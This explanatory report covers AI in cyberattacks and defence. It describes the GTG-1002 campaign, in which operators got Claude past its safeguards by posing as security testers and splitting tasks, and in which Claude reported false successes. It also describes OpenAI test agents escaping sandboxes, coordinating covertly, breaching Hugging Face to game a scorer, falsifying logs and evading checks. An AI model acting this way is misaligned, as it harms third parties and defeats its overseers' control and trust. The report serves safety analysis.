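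Ordinary customers don't get the same abilities, because OpenAI limits access to Astra's advanced cyber skills and adds filters around the model. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5 percent of the requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

Safeguards on one company's model also help for only a limited time. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions, are four to six months behind the best closed ones. He therefore expects open models to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027.

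### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Researchers' tests of what a model can do against a target can't show how attackers use models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

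The operators persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while an operator needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the next stage. If people do 10 to 20 percent of the work they used to, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations.

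Anthropic confirmed successful intrusions at only a handful of the targets. Claude's reports to its operators included passwords that did not work and public information presented as discoveries, so people had to check everything. The group mostly used standard security tools, which suggests that the gain came from coordinating existing methods with little effort rather than inventing new ones.

Many security researchers doubted the report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports complaints that Anthropic gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called it "made up" and others thought the company had overstated what happened. Researchers particularly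 doubted the autonomy figure, as the headline of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) indicates. Anthropic told CyberScoop that it could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China.

MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attackers' methods, has since added an entry for the campaign, but it closely follows Anthropic's description and so adds little independent confirmation. Anthropic benefits if people think its model is powerful, but its report also revealed that the operators had got past its safeguards, which a company would be unlikely to invent. The campaign itself is therefore easier to believe than the percentage, which depends heavily on what counts as "tactical work". Claude could have issued nearly all the commands while people made most of the important decisions.

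### Attacks involving AI in 2026

By late 2026, evidence was also coming from outside the companies that sell AI. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in networks. Its stated purpose is security testing, but the FBI says various attackers have used it since at least August. According to the alert, reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), some attackers went from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI adds that people with minimal technical skill can use ARTEX to attack many organisations at once.

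The clearest loss is the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, attackers compromised a supplier, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers and other downstream organisations. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* stresses that these were attempts, not confirmed breaches, and that the FBI named no hospital or government department breached with ARTEX. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* states that the compromise "gave access" to all 2,250, which goes beyond the FBI's wording. The article also relays CrowdStrike's claim that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

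The FBI found that the attackers preferred cheap Chinese models, especially from DeepSeek's Flash family, to the most advanced ones. The cheap models did not noticeably resist requests presented as security testing. ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. Researchers counted over 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by early November, although some may belong to legitimate testers.

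Amazon captured records of ARTEX agents on decoy systems that it runs to attract attackers. In one campaign, the agents searched for stolen login keys to commercial AI services, then used those keys to get the computing they needed to find more. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Such claims are weak evidence because AI agents sometimes report false successes, as Claude did to GTG-1002.

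The known losses that involve AI, excluding break-ins by agents being tested, are far smaller than the historical ones. The published figures for ARTEX are for numbers of people and sign-in attempts, not money. In 2017 attackers stole the details of about 147 million people from the American credit agency Equifax without today's AI. Some of the ARTEX thefts might also have happened with older tools, but the FBI doesn't estimate how many.

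People can easily blame AI for failures it didn't cause. In the week of the FBI's alert, Microsoft 365 failed, a technical disruption grounded flights across the United States for hours, and several large banks had problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking these outages to ARTEX. Officials later attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

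Attackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service that companies use to adjust their websites, and inserted malicious code into sites belonging to at least 178 organisations. The attack is a good example of how a flaw in one supplier's software can harm many organisations, but no official had connected it to AI when Stanton wrote on 17 November. Skinner also reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on state and local governments. Without a count or a description of the damage, this shows little more than that such attacks are common enough to notice.

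### Will defenders gain in the end?

Barak, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. In his Windows on Theory essay, he argues that AI could eventually make it practical to prove that complex, widely used programs are correct. It could also provide a small business or charity with dedicated security help around the clock, installing patches and watching for intruders. If law-abiding people have far more computing power than criminals and use it wisely, defenders should find more of the flaws first. He accepts that attackers may do better in the short run because they may adopt AI earlier.

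Defenders do have a real advantage in the long run. A software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and once it has fixed a flaw and customers have installed the fix, no attacker can use that flaw again. But companies also keep writing new code with new flaws. Suppose a company creates *c* flaws a month and finds and fixes a fraction *f* of its existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at

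$$N = \frac{c}{f}$$

If a company adds 100 new flaws a month and fixes a tenth of its existing ones each month, the total settles at 1,000. If AI triples the number of new flaws, because the company writes much more code, and only doubles the rate of fixing, the total rises to 1,500. If new flaws triple but AI makes fixing four times as fast, the total falls to 750. Barak's prediction therefore depends on companies spending much of what AI saves them on repairs, and the poor security of AI-written code so far suggests that many don't.

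Hospitals and local governments also struggle to install existing fixes. Barak points out that they often can't afford full-time staff to install patches and configure systems properly. A hospital can't restart a scanner while a patient is in it, and the scanner's manufacturer may have to approve any change to its software. WannaCry spread through NHS trusts two months after the patch came out. After an attack on the London borough of Hackney in 2020, Britain's data-protection regulator found that the council had failed to keep all its devices patched. The attackers encrypted about 440,000 files, and some services did not return to normal until 2022.

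AI could remove part of this delay by testing an update at night and installing it before the morning shift. But it can't patch a machine whose maker has stopped issuing updates, or pay for a replacement. Defenders' advantage in computing power may not help much either, because most of that power belongs to technology companies and attackers can target a town hall instead. Amazon's stolen keys suggest that criminals may even run their attacks on computing power someone else paid for.

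The balance between attackers and defenders is therefore likely to differ between organisations. A large cloud company that finds its own flaws and patches its own servers could gain from AI almost immediately. A hospital that takes four months to fix half its machines would face attackers with Astra-like abilities in 2027 while still running years-old software. Attackers could easily keep their advantage over such places for longer than the fast transition lasts.

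Barak suggests that defenders might eventually secure many different systems by protecting and updating a common AI layer. One repair could then protect thousands of places that can't hire specialists. But these places would all rely on the same supplier, so a faulty update could disrupt many of them at once. For example, one faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million machines.

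## When AI agents under test broke into real organisations

People chose the targets of the GTG-1002 and ARTEX attacks. But in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on practice targets, and the agents attacked Hugging Face to try to pass the test.

The fullest accounts come from OpenAI and three outside researchers. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

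### What OpenAI was testing

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must write a working exploit. It proves that it has broken in by submitting a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI uses such tests to find out what a model can do before deciding which safeguards the model needs, so OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but could install software from a package store that OpenAI ran for its agents.

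OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95 percent of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described the research model as a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI later said it had never intended to release it.

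Some of the tasks were mistakenly impossible, because the vulnerability in question couldn't reveal the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

### How the agents started working together

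OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On 8 July an agent that had spent hours on an impossible task found that it could use the package store to leave messages for other agents, and it asked them for help. Over 50 agents were posting there within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. It also had agents recruit volunteers, preferably those with little budget left, for risky experiments. A volunteer might crash its own practice target, and so fail its task, to give the others a clue about how the test worked.

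Communication made the group far more capable than any single agent. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way into some system. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent, and if that agent can tell the others how, they can all get in.

This is roughly what happened at Hugging Face. By 9 July the agents had regained internet access and taken over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running online. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials, already exposed online, and posted them for the rest. Early the next morning the same group found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined.

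### The damage at Hugging Face

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on a single machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

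Customers lost much less. An account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, and some technical records of searches. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders tampered with public models or datasets, and the company found its published software clean. Malicious code in that software could have turned the intrusion into a supply-chain attack on everyone who downloaded it.

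Besides the program on Modal, the agents used a customer's account at an unnamed storage company to keep stolen keys and attack tools. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. Modal said its own platform remained secure.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts, and the company cut the agents off on 13 July. When it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. An organisation without the staff or computers to run such a model would not have had this option.

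### Seven weeks of warning signs

The agents had been getting round OpenAI's restrictions since May, during training and earlier tests.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | An OpenAI team noticed some of this at around this time |
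| 26–27 June | Became administrators of the store and probed the research network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym but let the test run |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and found Hugging Face credentials | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
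| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and announced its role |

OpenAI had assumed its sandboxes were isolated because they had no direct internet access, but they shared a package store that could reach the internet. Permissions were also too loose. Many agents used the same login for the store, and a flaw let them turn it into an administrator's login.

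Monitoring partly worked. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and responders correctly identified both the test and the message board, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Part of the difficulty may be that an alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss during a test in which the agents are supposed to hack.

Internal reporting also failed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the package store's failure in July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They therefore treated the problem as an ordinary security breach and fixed the flaw they knew about. Rebuilding the store happened to delete the message board, but the agents made another within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings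 and failed to act on them.

OpenAI also relied on Hugging Face to discover the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly three days before OpenAI's own alert on 19 July. OpenAI recognised the connection partly because stolen credentials in its files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. If the victim had been a small company without good monitoring, the intrusion could have lasted longer.

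### Why the agents attacked

The agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Within hours of setting up the July message board, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool one, and they broke into Hugging Face partly to look for information about it.

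Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on stealing answers, and calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are close, since under both the agents were trying to pass a test, and most agents mentioned both the scorer and solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 mentioned the first and 89 the second. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions for about 30, though the researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

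Some also wrote that they wanted to help the other agents, even when this would not improve their own score. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate using an official tool, and it believes the model carried this habit into situations where the tool was unavailable. An agent that found the message board met hundreds of others working on the same project and often joined in.

The reasoning these models write out before they act shows that many of them recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and carried on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided an action that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, but it did not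 object to hacking. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so.

Agents also tried to deceive, mostly to fool a scorer they imagined was grading them. In at least 96 transcripts, they falsified the record of some of their commands, apparently to test on a small scale a method for faking a legitimate solution. Agents also tried to evade automated security checks, and sometimes gave malicious changes innocent descriptions. The researchers found only weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, but may have missed better-hidden attempts.

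None of this shows a settled intention to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This is only partly reassuring, because an intruder can do damage without wanting to. The agents had knocked out OpenAI's package store in early July by using it too heavily. If they had done the same to a hospital's booking system, patients would have missed appointments.

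### Incidents at other developers and evaluators

Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to a METR account relayed by The Decoder.

An agent can also cause harm without escaping from a test. If someone leaves the internet connection open by mistake, an agent told to attack a practice network may be able to reach a real one while following its instructions. Better-behaved models would only partly solve this, because even a model that follows instructions perfectly needs some way to tell which targets are real.

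The UK's AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite its report as a sign that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. According to Dubach, OpenAI said the incidents involving AISI and the evaluation company Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. Problems at evaluators suggest that haste is not the whole explanation, since most people would expect a public agency or a specialist firm to be more careful than a developer in a hurry. But we can't tell from a count of incidents how often agents behave this way without also knowing how many tests ran without trouble, and companies that search their records harder will find more incidents.

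### Would this happen in ordinary use?

OpenAI argues that the test conditions were very different from those in its products. The agents had no cyber filters, only brief general instructions, and in some cases far more computing budget than any customer gets. The budget mattered because agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. Wijk and his co-authors think cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the attack's actions.

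After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents working on ExploitGym tasks attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions from its commercial coding product cut that rate by more than 99 percent. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the records OpenAI tried it on. These results are encouraging, but no one outside the company has reported replicating them. The reduction would also matter less if customers ran the model a hundred times as often as OpenAI tests it.

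The missing filters make it harder to explain the earliest incidents, which didn't start with hacking tasks. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the package store to reach the internet. The message of 12 May came from an agent that needed a missing file of protein data. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, found no button for it, and took full control of its test computer to change the time directly. Training rewarded some of these tricks, which made the model more likely to repeat them, and OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common as training went on.

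An AI agent with a company login could run into broken links and missing files, as office workers do every day. A model that has learned to go round obstacles might treat the company's access rules as another one. These were training runs, not deployments in customers' offices, so they show where the tendency came from but not how often it would survive in a finished product.

The test conditions are a better guide to what criminals could do. Someone with an open-weight model can run thousands of copies without filters and let them share what they find. OpenAI expects criminals to build such groups of agents deliberately and make them more sophisticated than its own. The agents at Hugging Face wasted much effort on duplicated work, failed experiments and a scorer that didn't exist, whereas a criminal would give them a clear goal.

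### Investigation and responsibility

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions they would cover, and could remove confidential details from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mark gaps in the text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

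They needed it because most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of words or word fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, although it was one of the two models under investigation. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. The numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from logs that people could check in other ways. The findings about motives and deception depend much more on the model's judgement.

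Several important questions were outside the investigation's remit, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI handled the incident. In late July, just before the investigation began, METR called on AI companies to log such cases systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

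Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, and says it would be an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had done this. But Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, and a court convicted him under the same law. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a law written for people who deliberately break into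 computers fits this case badly.

But if lack of intent were a complete defence, a developer could ignore warnings for weeks and leave the victim to pay for the clean-up. A negligence claim seems a better fit than a criminal charge. A court would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue would probably be central.

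## Ways to prevent and limit cyberattacks

Companies can make cyberattacks less likely before they release an AI system, give defenders a head start when they release it, and prepare for attacks that succeed anyway. Imperfect safeguards can work well together. If four independent safeguards each stop half of all attacks, only about 6 percent get past all four. But safeguards often fail for the same reason. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave every agent its own sandbox, but the package store they shared became a way out of every sandbox.

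### Before release

Adversarial testing can find flaws but can't show that none are left, so a developer also has to limit what an attacker could do with a flaw that testers missed. Narrow permissions are the main way to do this. If a clinic's booking agent can add appointments but can't delete them or open medical notes, an attacker who takes it over could fill the calendar with fake patients, which staff could clear in a morning. Someone has to decide what access the agent needs, though, and update its permissions whenever its job changes.

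Outside auditors have less reason than employees to overlook a problem that would delay a launch. How much they find depends on their time and access. The METR and Redwood investigators had six days at OpenAI and already knew which incident to look into. An auditor checking a model before release has no known incident to start from and would probably need longer. Developers who choose their own auditors can pick lenient ones, so it would help if a regulator or an insurer chose them.

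### Project Glasswing

A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few approved users and later to everyone else. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so software makers who get it first can fix some flaws before criminals have anything comparable. The value of this head start depends on how fast they fix them. If a model can find 1,000 flaws in a program, a maker that fixes 100 a month will fix 600 during a six-month lead, while one that fixes 10 a month will fix only 60.

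Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners instead of releasing it to the public. The partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health-care providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

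Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans these projects itself and passes on what it finds. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, covering Mythos Preview and its other models.

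| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The dashboard had shown 421 patches in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). At that pace, clearing the remaining 4,458 reports would take over three years, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is smaller because some reports are duplicates or mistakes.

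Garrity, one of the project's most persistent critics, works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. The company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the dashboard's figure. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already called the data "fishy" and complained that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but that doesn't explain why its two counts of fixes differ.

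The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside firms judged 94 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that includes flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In October Anthropic launched a service that sends findings to willing projects without this outside review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Claude also seems to overstate how serious flaws are. Garrity found that, of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious.

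VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger was overstated. This is weak evidence either way, because the project aims to fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which began in May 2026, admits far more organisations. OpenAI's ordinary products have filters that block most cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak removes many of those filters for approved users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. The programme has one tier for common defensive work and another, with specialised models, for more sensitive jobs. By September, OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including security companies and police forces.

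That month OpenAI promised $1 billion of help for organisations such as water utilities, local governments, small banks and open-source projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the help is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that OpenAI wants recipients to use the credit within six months. A water company could use it to help find a flaw in its control software, but not to pay a technician to install the fix. OpenAI also offers training and technical assistance, and is running a pilot with a non-profit centre that shares information about threats with American public bodies. It hasn't said how many organisations are in the pilot.

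AI has already helped defenders find and fix a small number of flaws. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI gave utilities and states a much smaller package of help, and their teams developed and checked patches without interrupting the water supply. The EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used by EU institutions, all since fixed, according to the company's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Poland's cyber-response team found six in the software of MikroTik routers and confirmed that the maker's fixes stopped attacks it had observed. OpenAI also reports that NATO uses up to 300 billion units of text a month, but that figure measures only how much NATO uses the models.

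### Can AI write the patches?

If people can't write patches fast enough, AI might write them instead. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that could find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition.

For the August 2025 final, the organisers planted flaws in the projects' code. The finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA reports this as 86 percent found and 68 percent patched, up from 37 and 25 percent in the previous year's semifinal. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* instead gives 77 and 61 percent for the final, because it divides by 70 planted flaws, while the higher percentages match a total of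 63. The systems patched about 80 percent of the planted flaws they found.

The average patch took 45 minutes, and the average successful task cost about $152. A task could be proving that a flaw exists or writing a patch, so $152 covers only part of the work of dealing with a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that was patched. That figure overstates the cost of patching a flaw, because the seven teams repeated each other's work and also looked for real flaws. Even $8,300 is little compared with the damage from a serious breach.

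The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C. The teams produced 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C ones, a worrying gap because operating systems and many devices run on C. Finalists paid through a follow-up scheme to work on important open-source software had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

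### Hospitals, councils and volunteers

Writing a patch quickly is of little use if organisations are slow to install it. Health-care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an American health-research official cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If patching happens at a steady rate, 94 percent of health-care systems would still be exposed a month after a patch comes out, compared with about two thirds of systems elsewhere. Cutting the time to write the patch from two weeks to 45 minutes would shorten the 491 days by less than 3 percent.

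Early access for defenders may make this worse for a while. Epoch AI found that notable organisations published around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Suppose a town council uses software affected by 2 percent of them, and its only IT employee needs two hours to test and install each patch. She would spend 60 hours that month on patches, over a third of her working time. If she falls behind, attackers can study the published fixes to find the flaws she hasn't patched yet.

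Small organisations would probably gain more from having someone else run their security than from access to a powerful model. The maker of a booking system could host it and install patches for its customers, or ten councils could share a security team. OpenAI is also putting its models into products that security companies already sell, as described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). This suits a hospital that already pays a security company but has nobody to run an AI model. However, it makes many customers dependent on the same supplier.

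Open-source maintainers are short of time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed longer to design patches, and a serious bug takes two weeks to fix on average. The 5,087 reports in November went to 680 projects, or about seven and a half each. At two weeks per report, a volunteer working alone on one project would need about three and a half months.

Technology companies have started several schemes to help secure open-source software. In June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded Akrites, a shared incident-response team for critical open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). More than 30 projects, including Python and curl, have joined an OpenAI initiative to turn reported flaws into fixes, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for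 open-source security, but TNW (2026) notes that a person still has to approve each patch from Anthropic's scanner, so AI saves volunteers some of the work of writing patches but not of reviewing them. Paying maintainers would address the shortage more directly than giving them credits.

Anthropic will also give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It normally waits up to 90 days, but from 1 January 2027 it will aim for 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others and seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for two more weeks, and Anthropic promises to send reports at a pace they can sustain.

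Shorter deadlines could help because someone else's model may find the same flaw. If criminals have a 5 percent chance of finding it each month, they have a 14 percent chance over three months. But if the deadline passes with no patch, publishing the flaw reveals it to criminals as well as users. Shorter deadlines therefore make people safer only if they lead to earlier patches, which is doubtful when the work falls to a volunteer who already spends every weekend on the project.

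### When an attack gets through

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) sorts society's defences by when they take effect. Some make a harmful use of AI less likely, some stop it from succeeding, and others reduce the damage if it succeeds. For attacks on infrastructure, its examples of the last kind are spare capacity, plans for rapid repair and compensation for victims.

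Updates are also a risk, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. A supplier can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small group first. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million machines, though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. If it had first sent the update to 1 percent of those machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. A two-hour delay is usually worthwhile even when the update protects against a fast exploit.

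Prompt incident reports let other organisations block an attack before it reaches them. A victim may prefer to keep quiet, because reporting is embarrassing and mostly benefits others. Legal protection for those who report quickly would make reporting easier, as would letting them report without being publicly named.

Backups have to be kept where an intruder can't reach them. When NotPetya hit Maersk, it wiped nearly every server that kept track of users and permissions on the company's network. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that one copy survived in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected it. A company can deliberately keep a copy offline and practise restoring it.

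An organisation also needs a way to work while its computers are down. The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro ran some of its plants by hand after an attack in 2019. A hospital can keep printed lists of patients, medicines and phone numbers, and have staff practise with them. Suppose an attack shuts down a hospital's systems for ten days. If staff working on paper can still see 70 percent of patients, the hospital loses the equivalent of three days' work, compared with seven if they can see only 30 percent.

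### What the law requires

The main laws in Europe and the United States now require some of these measures, but they take effect at different times.

| Law | Main requirement | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Report exploited flaws | September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Design products securely and provide updates | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Test adversarially, secure the model, report serious incidents | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
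| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Withstand errors and attacks | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | January 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send more detail within 72. Volunteers who publish free software without selling it are largely exempt. The Act mostly leaves out software that runs purely as an online service, so it covers many AI assistants only in part.

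High-risk systems under the AI Act include those used in hiring and essential services. Their developers were due to meet the security requirements from August 2026, but the EU postponed this to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, got an extra year, until August 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also lets a hurried employer use a high-risk system throughout 2027, when Astra-like hacking abilities are likely to spread, before most of these rules apply.

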